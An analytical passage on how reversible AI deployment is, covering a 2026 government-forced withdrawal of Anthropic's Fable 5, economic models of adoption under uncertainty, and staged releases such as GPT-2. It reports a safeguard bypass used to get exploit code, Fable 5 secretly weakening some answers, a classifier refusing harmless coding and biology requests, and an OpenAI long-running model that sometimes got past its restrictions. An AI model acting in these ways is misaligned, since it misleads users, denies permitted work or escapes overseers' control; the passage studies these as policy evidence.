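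### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, released on 9 June. This is a good test case because access ended suddenly for everyone. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to stop any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model.

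Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that everyone else lost access too because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that before 10 pm, software that called either model was getting an error message recommending the older Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

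Businesses first had to find out where they were using the models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to look for internal tools, sales platforms and customer workflows that called either model, and to disable or reroute them. It warned that some software switches to a supplier's latest model automatically, so a company could have started depending on Fable 5 without anyone choosing it. Individual customers who had upgraded their accounts after 9 June could cancel by 20 June for a partial refund, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*.

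The most serious account of the damage comes from Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, which sued the government on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because AI moves so fast that a company that falls behind can never catch up. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reports that Legion dropped the case within days of the government changing its mind.

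There are reasons to discount the claim of "irreparable" harm. A plaintiff normally has to show such harm to get an urgent court order, so the word is partly a legal formula. Legion had been able to use Fable 5 for three days at most, it still had Opus 4.8, and any competitor that relied on Fable 5 lost it at the same time. Still, Legion described a three-day-old model as the tool at the center of its development. If that is accurate, some dependence forms within days, though dependence that recent is probably also easy to undo.

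The government reversed its order, but users did not get back exactly the model they had lost. It had issued the order after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which Opus 4.8 then answers instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of restricted coding and of refusals to answer basic biology questions.

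The withdrawal probably didn't remove much danger. Anthropic says that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the Chinese Kimi series, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this finding, but other companies could easily check it. If the finding is right, people could still get the reported capability from other models after access to Fable 5 ended.

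Another early fault in Fable 5 shows how records can make repair possible. At launch the model gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. After developers protested, Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make every such substitution visible. Developers who had already relied on a weakened answer could not tell which one it was. But Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, mainly to investigate misuse, and those records might have let it identify the affected answers.

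### Who had the power and who had the will

Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 at any time and saw no reason to. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get the company to pause the release. When that failed, the administration used export controls, which it had never before applied to a particular advanced model. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as requirements for effective control of a risk. In June, Anthropic had the technical means and the government had the will to act, but the government's legal authority had to come from a law with a different purpose.

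Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. It adds that the government's motive is hard to judge because of its long quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but objected to recalling a model over one narrow way around its safeguards. It said that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

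Interests also affected how the dispute ended. Anthropic considered the reported problem minor but built the new classifier anyway and promised the government earlier access to future models. Fortune (2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government able to turn its models off. A developer under this kind of pressure may correct a fault it considers minor, while an equally commercial developer that no government is pressing may leave a real fault uncorrected.

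### The price of being able to withdraw

People have less reason to build on a model that may be withdrawn. The lesson for American developers, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026), is that the government can suspend their flagship products with little warning. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, Ashish Tandon, head of the security company Indusface, says the shutdown broke the assumption that the best technology "stays available to anyone who licenses it". Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* reports that the shutdown also strengthened calls for India to build its own models.

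A simple calculation shows how the risk affects a user's decision. Suppose that fitting work to a model costs $A$ and then brings a benefit of $g$ a month, and that each month there is a probability $p$ that the model disappears or changes so much that the work is lost. The model will last $1/p$ months on average, so the effort is worthwhile if

$$\frac{g}{p} > A$$

Suppose $A$ is £15,000 and $g$ is £1,000, both invented figures. The user goes ahead if $p$ is 5%, because the expected benefit is £20,000, but not if $p$ is 10%, because the expected benefit is then only £10,000. The benefit the user gives up in the second case is a real cost of reversibility, even if nobody ever withdraws the model.

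Anyone worried about entrenchment should welcome some of this lost investment, because a user who has built less around a model has less to lose when it is withdrawn. The risk also changes what people spend money on. The freight company from earlier might write fewer prompt lines that fit only one model and keep a larger set of old invoices with known customs codes. It can use those invoices to test any model, so the next change would cost less.

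But some of the discouraged investment is in safety. A hospital may need months to test a sepsis model on its own patients. If the model is likely to change before the test ends, the hospital may decide not to use it or, worse, may use it untested. Frequent updates cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since each one can invalidate tests and prompts adjusted to the previous version. Even a correction can break working software. A program that used Fable 5 for a routine coding task on 10 June might have got its answer from Opus 4.8 in July.

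The objection is strongest against changes that users cannot predict. A developer may be able to withdraw a model within hours but rarely do so, and users who know what would trigger a withdrawal can plan for one. In October 2026 users still could not plan this way. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, writes that the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear even which models it covered. Better preparation also reduces the disruption. Even a small measure like the error message that pointed to Opus 4.8 helped, because a programmer who saw it knew which replacement to try that evening.

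### Keeping old versions

A developer can store an old version without anyone using it, or keep offering it to customers. Storage costs very little and makes a rollback possible. OpenAI could undo the sycophantic update to GPT-4o only because it still had the previous version. Storing a model doesn't keep its faults in use, so the main drawback is the need to protect the weights from theft.

Whether to keep offering the old version is harder to judge. Doing so helps people who have fitted their work to it and lets users check the developer's claim that the new version is better, but it also leaves every known fault of the old version in use. If the fault mostly affects the person who chooses the version, such as a novelist who likes a model's older, clumsier style, the developer can reasonably leave the choice to them. With a sepsis model, the hospital chooses the version but patients suffer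 if it misses a case, so the hospital's wish to avoid the work of switching should count for much less.

Correcting a fault that attackers exploit does not stop them if they can still choose the uncorrected version. If Anthropic had offered the Fable 5 of 9 June alongside the version with the new classifier, anyone who wanted to use the reported technique would have picked the older one. However, the classifier is separate from the model, so in principle a developer can correct some faults by putting newer filters around an old model that people know well, without taking the model away. This works for dangerous requests that a filter can recognise. It would do little about sycophancy, which runs through a model's ordinary replies, and it does not work for downloaded weights, because the user decides whether to run the filter.

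## When early deployment is worth the risk: economic models of learning and irreversibility

Since 2023, economists have tried to work out how fast a society should adopt AI when it does not yet know how harmful AI is and may be unable to reverse its adoption. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how society learns about the harm. Society should adopt AI slowly if it can learn simply by waiting, but if it can learn only by using AI, early use can be worth the risk even when some of that use is permanent.

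### Learning with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it strikes at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Society grows more confident with every quiet year, whether or not anyone is using the technology. If $p$ is the probability that a disaster is coming and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which a real one would strike, then

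$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\lambda p(1-p)$$

In the numerical example, $p$ starts at 20% and a real disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, $p$ falls to about 8%.

A planner acting for society should move a sector to the new technology once

$$N - O > p\lambda\eta\left[\frac{O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(D-1)N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

Here $N$ and $O$ are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, which grow at the rates $g_N$ and $g_O$. The left side is the sector's gain this year from switching. On the right, $p\lambda$ is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is a stuck sector's loss from then on, which is the old output it could have gone back to plus the amount by which the damage exceeds its new output. $D$ is the damage as a multiple of the new output, and $\rho$ is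 the planner's discount rate.

Acemoglu and Lensman set $\eta$ at one half and let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If it grows 1.8 points faster, the best path takes almost 60 years, because in the model the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. The planner discounts the future at 4% a year, so when the technology grows at 3.8%, damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage today. The most dangerous sectors therefore have to wait longer for the faster technology, although the safest sector adopts it sooner. By the condition above, the safest sector should switch to the faster technology after about 9 years and to the slower one after about 18.

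These times depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. In the model, the two technologies start out equally good, so a sector gives up nothing at first by waiting. If the new one started slightly more than 25% better, the safest sector should switch at once, although the most dangerous one would still wait about 34 years. The speed of learning matters even more. If a real disaster took two years to arrive on average instead of 20, full adoption would take less than 12 years. The 40-year figure is therefore a poor guide to AI policy, but the order of adoption, in which the sectors that could do the least damage go first, is a more reliable result.

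Private firms would adopt AI faster than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman cite AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media companies. In the model, a separate tax for each sector would correct this. A cruder remedy is a regulatory sandbox, which here lets low-damage sectors decide freely whether to adopt while the others have to wait until a set date.

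Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes fall short because developers disagree about how risky their systems are and a regulator cannot observe their beliefs. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

### Learning through use

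Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that years without observed harm are informative only if people are using the technology. In his model, society can discover a harm only if people adopt the technology, and wider adoption makes discovery more likely. He calls this "learning by doing". He calls the process in the earlier model "lab learning", because in that model society could learn just as much with the technology kept in a laboratory.

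Acemoglu and Lensman defended their assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also accepted that early adoption might help society learn, but left that question for later research. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the first version of their paper, lists such learning as one reason to favour speed, especially if society is selective about where it adopts first.

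Each assumption fits some harms. Gans writes that lab learning works when the process being studied behaves the same way in the lab as in the world, as with drugs, building materials and most physical products. The first Epic sepsis model fits this assumption because a hospital could have found its weakness in old records. Learning by doing fits harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it.

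Both sides of the dispute use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman use them to illustrate irreversibility, because it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. Gans uses them to illustrate learning by doing, because AI may demoralise students at first by making assessment harder but later give them new ways to learn, and a laboratory test would reveal only the first effect. Both could be right. Schools would then be a particularly hard case, because society could learn about the harm only by deploying AI in them, which it may not be able to reverse.

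Slow effects, such as the gradual loss of a skill, fit neither assumption well, because they need both users and time to appear.

### Gans's model when adoption is reversible

Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses the share $x$ of the economy that adopts AI. Full adoption brings a benefit $b$ in each period, and partial adoption brings a proportional share. With probability $p$, AI is harmful, and full adoption then also does harm $d$ in each period. Since $d$ is larger than $b$, a planner who knew about the harm would not use AI. If AI is harmful, the planner learns this by the end of the first period with probability $x$. The planner then chooses again for the second period, which counts $r$ times as much as the first.

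The first period is worth $x(b-pd)$ on average. If the harm comes to light, which happens with probability $px$, the planner stops and the second period is worth nothing. If no bad news arrives, the planner has more reason to think AI is safe and adopts fully. This brings $b$, less $d$ in the cases where AI is harmful but nobody noticed, which have probability $p(1-x)$. The total is

$$V = x(b-pd) + r\left[(1-px)b - p(1-x)d\right]$$

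For an optimist, meaning a planner who expects AI to do more good than harm ($b>pd$), $V$ rises with $x$ all the way, so full early adoption is best. At $x=1$ any harm is certain to come to light, and the total becomes

$$V = b - pd + r(1-p)b$$

A pessimist ($b<pd$) who adopts nothing learns nothing, adopts nothing later either, and gets zero. Small amounts of adoption are worse than that, because they bring expected losses and too little information to change the planner's mind. So the pessimist should adopt either fully or not at all, and full adoption wins when the last expression is positive:

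$$p < \frac{(1+r)b}{d+rb}$$

Gans's 2024 draft prints the denominator as $d-rb$, which is a slip, since the expression just above it in the draft leads to $d+rb$.

For an example, let $b$ be 1, $d$ be 4, $r$ be 0.9 and $p$ be 20%. Full early adoption is worth $0.2+0.72=0.92$. If the planner adopted fully but never received any news, it would be worth only $0.2\times1.9=0.38$. The other 0.54 comes from being able to stop. The limit on $p$ is 39%, whereas a planner who could not learn would refuse to adopt at anything above 25%. At 30%, for instance, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. (With the misprinted denominator the limit would be 61%, but at a probability of 50% full adoption already has a value of −0.55.)

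Measures that make the harm less severe, such as better cyberdefences, also make learning less valuable. If $d$ fell from 4 to 3 in the example, full adoption would be worth 1.12, but being able to stop would contribute only 0.36 of that. Gans concludes that the more a government invests in limiting harm, the less it needs to speed up adoption in order to learn.

### Gans's model when adoption is irreversible

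Now suppose that the planner can add to first-period adoption but can never reduce it. If the harm comes to light, the share $x$ goes on running at a net loss of $x(d-b)$. This happens with probability $px$, so the planner has to subtract $rpx^2(d-b)$ from the reversible total. Collecting terms gives

$$V = (x+r)(b-pd) + rpx(1-x)(d-b)$$

The first term is what adoption would be worth if nobody learned anything. The second is the value of learning. In it, $x$ is the chance that a real harm comes to light, and $1-x$ is the share of the economy that can still stay out. At $x=0$ nobody learns anything, and at $x=1$ nobody can use what they have learned. The best amount lies where the derivative is zero:

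$$b-pd+rp(d-b)(1-2x)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{b-pd}{2rp(d-b)}$$

In the example this is 69%, which is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for waiting a period without learning anything. The draft's formula for $x$ would give 94%, which is a second slip.

If $p$ is below about 15%, the formula gives more than 100%, and the planner should adopt fully even though it can't reverse the decision. Some pessimists should also adopt. When $p$ is 28%, starting with 42% of the economy is worth about 0.03, slightly more than the zero from staying out. Few pessimists fall in this range, though. The draft puts its upper end at 33% in this example, but the planner does better by never adopting once $p$ reaches about 29%.

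Gans compares each case with one in which the planner cannot learn at all:

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and some pessimists faster |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly |

In the irreversible case, an optimist has a reason to delay, which is why the best start in the example is 69% and not 100%. The table therefore doesn't fully support the claim in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his article, that there is "no reason to delay" when only real use can reveal a harm.

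We can use the same numbers to calculate how good a laboratory would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose a lab finds a real harm with probability $m$ during the first period, whatever the level of adoption. The value of learning is then $rpm(1-x)(d-b)$, and each unit of early adoption gains 0.2 and loses $0.54m$. So the planner should hold back entirely if the lab has more than a 37% chance of finding the harm, and should adopt fully if the chance is lower. With a perfect lab, waiting is worth 0.72, much more than the 0.43 from learning by doing. This is a strong argument for better pre-release testing wherever adoption is hard to undo.

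### How knowledge and entrenchment grow with scale

In Gans's irreversible case, 10% adoption has a 10% chance of revealing a real harm and permanently commits 10% of the economy. Real systems need not keep these two numbers equal. The model becomes more useful if they can differ, which takes it beyond what Gans wrote. Let $s$ be the chance that first-period use reveals a real harm, and let $e$ be the share of the economy that is then stuck. For an optimist the total is

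$$V = x(b-pd) + r(b-pd) + rp(d-b)\,s(1-e)$$

Setting $s=x$ and $e=0$ in the formula gives Gans's reversible case, and setting $s=e=x$ gives his irreversible case. The table shows the formula's results for the same numbers as before.

| First period | Chance of revealing a real harm ($s$) | Share stuck ($e$) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption, reversible | 100% | 0 | 0.92 |
| Full adoption, irreversible | 100% | 100% | 0.38 |
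| 69% adoption, irreversible | 69% | 69% | 0.43 |
| 10% pilot that reveals any harm | 100% | 10% | 0.69 |
| 10% pilot that reveals nothing | 0 | 10% | 0.20 |

Deploying in stages helps when knowledge grows faster with scale than entrenchment does. If a 10% pilot were certain to reveal any harm, starting there would be worth 0.69, far more than going straight to full adoption. But if the harm showed only at full scale, no pilot would reveal anything, so every smaller start would be worth less than 0.38 and going in stages would only postpone the benefits.

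Rare faults in a large service resemble the first of these pilots. If a service has five billion conversations a week, a one-in-a-million fault would occur about 500 times in the first week of a 10% pilot. Even if users reported only one case in a hundred, at least one report would be almost certain. Effects of scale resemble the second pilot, since a trial with a tenth of all job applicants would mostly show those applicants doing well with their better cover letters.

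A deployment can also become entrenched while it is still small. The Pentagon's classified networks were a tiny part of Claude's total use, yet removing the model from them took seven months. A developer who starts with a few large customers because they are easy to monitor may be choosing the users who will find it hardest to stop. A pilot of the same size among people who ask occasional questions would be far easier to reverse, but the developer would learn nothing about how the system behaves inside a targeting system or a hospital.

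Partial reversibility changes the answer a good deal. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck. If half of first-period adoption is stuck in Gans's model, so that $e=x/2$, the best choice in the example is full adoption at once, worth 0.65. Holding back is better only when more than about 69% of what society adopts would be stuck. Making adoption fully reversible would raise its value from 0.43 to 0.92, so society should be willing to give up almost half of one period's full benefit for it. In a Project Syndicate commentary, Gans (2024) recommended small-scale experiments while damage is still easy to limit, along with reforms that make AI adoption more reversible.

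### Losing the political power to reverse

Gans treats reversibility as a fixed property of the technology, but Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that it shrinks as the industry grows. He accepts that society learns mostly by doing and so needs the industry to grow. As it grows, however, the industry also gains political influence, which it can use to stop the government from acting on those lessons. He describes this as a race between a new interest group and policymakers trying to find the right rules.

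Callander says an industry's political weight depends on how many voters work in it and its supply chain, whether those voters live where the electoral system gives their votes influence, how much the public likes the industry, and how much money it has. Political weight therefore doesn't follow directly from sales. He cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, since it used the enormous market values of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

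His argument can be added to the worked example. Suppose that when a harm is discovered, the industry blocks any reversal with a probability equal to its share of the economy. The government can then reverse adoption 90% of the time if adoption is at 10%, but never if adoption is complete. The best initial level of adoption becomes 68%, worth 0.51, compared with 0.92 for a government that can always act. The assumption about blocking is invented, but the example shows why Callander cares about institutions at least as much as about the speed of adoption. A government that kept its power to act could safely let the industry grow, and would learn faster as a result.

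He also describes lock-in that comes from politics alone. The first firms in a market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that favour their own approach. Later firms then have a reason to copy that approach instead of trying something safer or better, because a rival using the same approach is harder to shut out. When harm from that approach comes to light, there may be no developed alternative to switch to. Gans, who worries about this for other reasons, suggests that governments fund AI designs that the market is neglecting.

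Callander proposes two kinds of remedy. The first is to shield regulation from the industry's political influence. A legislature could give authority over AI to an independent agency, which the industry would find harder to influence through elected politicians, though it may still capture the agency itself. A new agency would be less prone to capture than an existing one. Callander asks how different American finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had been created before the abuses of the 2000s instead of after them. If the legislature doesn't create a new agency, it could at least decide early which existing one is in charge, so that firms can't seek out the friendliest.

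His second remedy is to shape the industry so that the sources of political influence aren't concentrated in the same companies. For example, regulation might separate the firms with the most money from those with many employees and a sympathetic public, perhaps by keeping developers of large models out of the business of selling apps. Callander doesn't discuss it, but this separation could make systems harder to replace, because separate companies have to connect their products through contracts and software interfaces.

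Callander's chapter is a short theoretical argument, and the events of 2026 support it only in part. The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 in June suggests that the industry was not yet too strong for a government that wanted to act. But nobody had settled the government's authority in advance, so it had to fall back on export controls, which is roughly the situation Callander warns about.

### A speed limit on deployment

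*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A firm raises the scale of its technology step by step and can never lower it. The firm learns from scaling up and from the passage of time. Some side effects may become visible only after enough scaling and enough time, so the model can represent the slow effects that fit neither earlier model. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator does, and it favors the technology more than society does because it gets an outsized share of the gains or ignores some of the harm.

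In one economic model, the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants. The rule that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

The reasoning behind the proof is fairly simple. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator could achieve by steering the technology directly. The speed limit guarantees a result at least that good. If the firm goes up to the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stays below the cap, it probably has bad news or expects some. Because the firm is keener than the regulator to move fast, society gains on average when it holds back.

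A tax on scaling up lacks this guarantee. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), describes how a tax can fail when harms are sudden and extreme. As long as no disaster occurs, the firm becomes more optimistic, always just enough to justify paying the tax and continuing, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. The outcome can be arbitrarily bad. A hard cap stops the firm however optimistic it has become.

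Of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This matters because firms that expect a regulator to give in will plan for it. But the result assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, and Callander's argument gives reason to doubt that it could do so indefinitely.

Koh and Sanguanmoo give no figure for a cap on AI. They consider the 2023 call to pause training of the largest models premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught society a great deal without causing significant harm. They leave open who should set a cap and how to monitor it. Their model also treats all scaling up as permanent, which overstates the case for capping services that a developer can quickly switch off.

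### A ceiling on risk

The other models concern when society will find out whether AI is harmful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes a danger of irreversibly losing human control over AI and examines how quickly safety research can reduce it. In the model, a developer divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. A regulator wants to promise both that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that no step in development will come more than a year late, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

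Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. So if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 divided by 30), no rule would let the regulator keep both promises.

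Gan also describes a policy that comes close to this limit. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Since its computing power has quadrupled by then, it needs only an eighth of that power to repeat research that used to take half, and it can spend the rest on safety. The policy keeps both promises as long as research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. In that worst case, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and everything they would have received in the first two years.

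Slowing down can also increase the risk of catastrophe, because part of the danger in Gan's model comes from each month that a dangerous model exists, and a slower path adds months. If safety research achieved nothing, rules that cut the developer's capability research to 7.7% of its computing power would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Delay is useful only if someone learns something during it. The scenario assumes that half of the usual learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power and could come, for instance, from studying models already in use. Deployment therefore still helps, but most of the benefit comes from safety research.

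Gan took the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as judgments rather than estimates. The most useful result, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that a regulator cannot promise both low risk and little delay without evidence of how much safety research reduces danger. Nobody currently has a good way to measure that.

### What the models leave out

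Gans's model assumes that society survives the first period, notices the harm and chooses again, so it can't represent a catastrophe that prevents this. If $d$ were 100 instead of 4, full reversible adoption would be worthwhile only when the probability of harm was below 1.9%. Even that threshold is too high for a harm that makes correction impossible, because society would learn of the danger too late to act on it. The harm in his model also grows in proportion to adoption, whereas one dangerous AI model inside a single company might cause a catastrophe. For such harms, society has to learn from lab tests or from milder incidents with weaker systems. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society is indifferent to risk, so that a small chance of an enormous loss counts no more than a certain loss of the same average size. Most people would presumably accept a larger certain loss to avoid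 the gamble.

The models also leave out rivalry, or include it only as a fixed deadline, as Gan's does. Both sides of the original dispute ask what a single planner should do, but no single planner controls AI. A country or company that waits while a rival adopts gives up the benefits and still suffers some of the harm, which favours speed. But learning by doing also creates an incentive to wait, because information about a fault spreads to everyone. A hospital can let another hospital discover that a sepsis model misses patients. Adoption may therefore be too fast among developers competing for the lead and too slow among users who would rather learn from others' mistakes.

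The models also add up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Suppose a company in the worked example receives the whole benefit of 1 but bears only 1.5 of the harm of 4. Full early adoption is worthwhile for the company if the probability of harm is below 79%, although for society the limit is 39%. If the company bears less than 1 of the harm, it will keep using the system even after everyone knows the harm is real. A tax could in principle correct the company's choice, but it would not by itself help the people harmed in the first period. The formula treats their losses as part of what it takes to learn about the harm, and a planner who chooses full early adoption at a 30% chance of harm accepts those losses on their behalf.

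## Whether staged deployment reduces lock-in

In the economic models, starting small is better when it reveals much of the harm and leaves little of the economy locked into the system. Staged deployment is meant to create these conditions by widening access only if the results of the last step are good enough.

### How a staged deployment works

A plan for staged deployment has to specify who gets access at each step, what the developer measures, what result would prevent the next step, and who decides. For example, a company selling a model that picks customs codes might start with 1% of its customers for three weeks and record how often their clerks correct a code. If the clerks correct more than 2% of codes, access stays at 1%. The sales director should probably not make the decision, because their bonus may depend on expanding access.

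Iterative deployment does not require stages. A company could give each new model to all its users at once and still apply what it learns to the next one. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) notes that OpenAI argued for iterative deployment in its 2025 statement on safety and did not mention staged deployment. In the same article, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. If a new model differs a lot from the last one, the earlier lessons are less useful, and the developer has more reason to release the new model in stages.

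Staged deployment helps much less when each stage starts on schedule regardless of what the previous one showed. OpenAI rolled out its sycophantic GPT-4o update so quickly that the stages could have revealed a crash or an overloaded server, but not a fault that took a weekend to notice.

The plan also needs a default for when there is little evidence. Access can widen unless someone finds a problem, or it can stay as it is until the developer shows that the system works well. The choice matters most for faults that are hard to notice, because a developer who looks for harm and finds none may have missed it.

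### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's first staged release was of GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 the company published a small version and withheld the full one for fear of misuse. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its position in May to what it called a "staged release". It published four versions, with 124 million parameters (weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November.

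Anyone could download each version of GPT-2 as it was released, so the stages limited what the public could do with the model but not how many people could use it. Four research organisations studied the full model before its release. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its writing, and one at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it. OpenAI wrote in August that a research partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the full model, but it did not say how bad the findings would have to be.

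According to OpenAI, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions of GPT-2 at an average of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. The company took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest. The Middlebury team had shown that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extreme ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its default was therefore to release unless something went wrong.

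By November the last step protected very little, because other organisations had already released larger models. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. It could not have reversed any stage, because people kept the copies they had downloaded, so at each step it could only have withheld the next version.

In 2025 OpenAI and its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, disagreed about what the GPT-2 release had shown. OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 "outsized caution" and attributed this to an old belief that AI with human-level abilities would arrive suddenly. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that none of the caution rested on that belief. He said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that this was entirely consistent with the iterative deployment it now recommends.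 He also worried that the company was setting a burden of proof that would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to slow a release.

Brundage's account of the release is better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's description fits February 2019, when the company was withholding the model, but leaves out the next nine months of steps. The 2019 posts give misuse as the reason for caution and don't mention a sudden arrival. They do support OpenAI's claim that it was partly practising for later models. But the company expected the problems of large models to grow over time, which is a reason to practise even if progress is gradual.

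The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the caution differently in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Nobody knew in 2019 what the full GPT-2 model would do, and he says the point of going in steps is to "test that theory while still being able to turn the damn thing off". OpenAI could turn off the full model only until its release in November. Mowshowitz adds that iterative deployment is a good policy only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop, and GPT-2's criteria were too loose to help much with that.

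### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI carried out a reversible stage of deployment by giving some of its own staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It limited and monitored the model's use, and paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing tests, mostly suited to shorter tasks, had missed. Earlier models usually gave up and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past its restrictions.

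The developer then turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and found that a model that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. Its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps that each look harmless can lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who may let the work continue after a false alarm. The developer also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

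OpenAI checked these safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The check was inexact because the model doesn't act the same way each time. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

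OpenAI was reporting on itself, and it gives no figures for how much more the safeguards caught. Its own staff judged the severity of what the safeguards missed. The company also has an interest in its conclusion that the episode confirms the value of its deployment policy. Still, it makes the unflattering admission that its tests failed, and its main claim is plausible. A small group found the faults quickly because they were common in long tasks.

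Pausing was easy because few people depended on the model yet. The staff had used it only briefly and could return to other models. A first stage should work this way, but it shows little about what would happen after a year, when researchers had built their projects around such a model. The stage also limited only who could use the model and did not contain the model's actions. One of the model's results reached a public site, where other people used it.

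The most lasting benefit may be the new tests. OpenAI can run them on the next long-running model before any of its staff begin to rely on it, and may then catch faults that were first found only through real use.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

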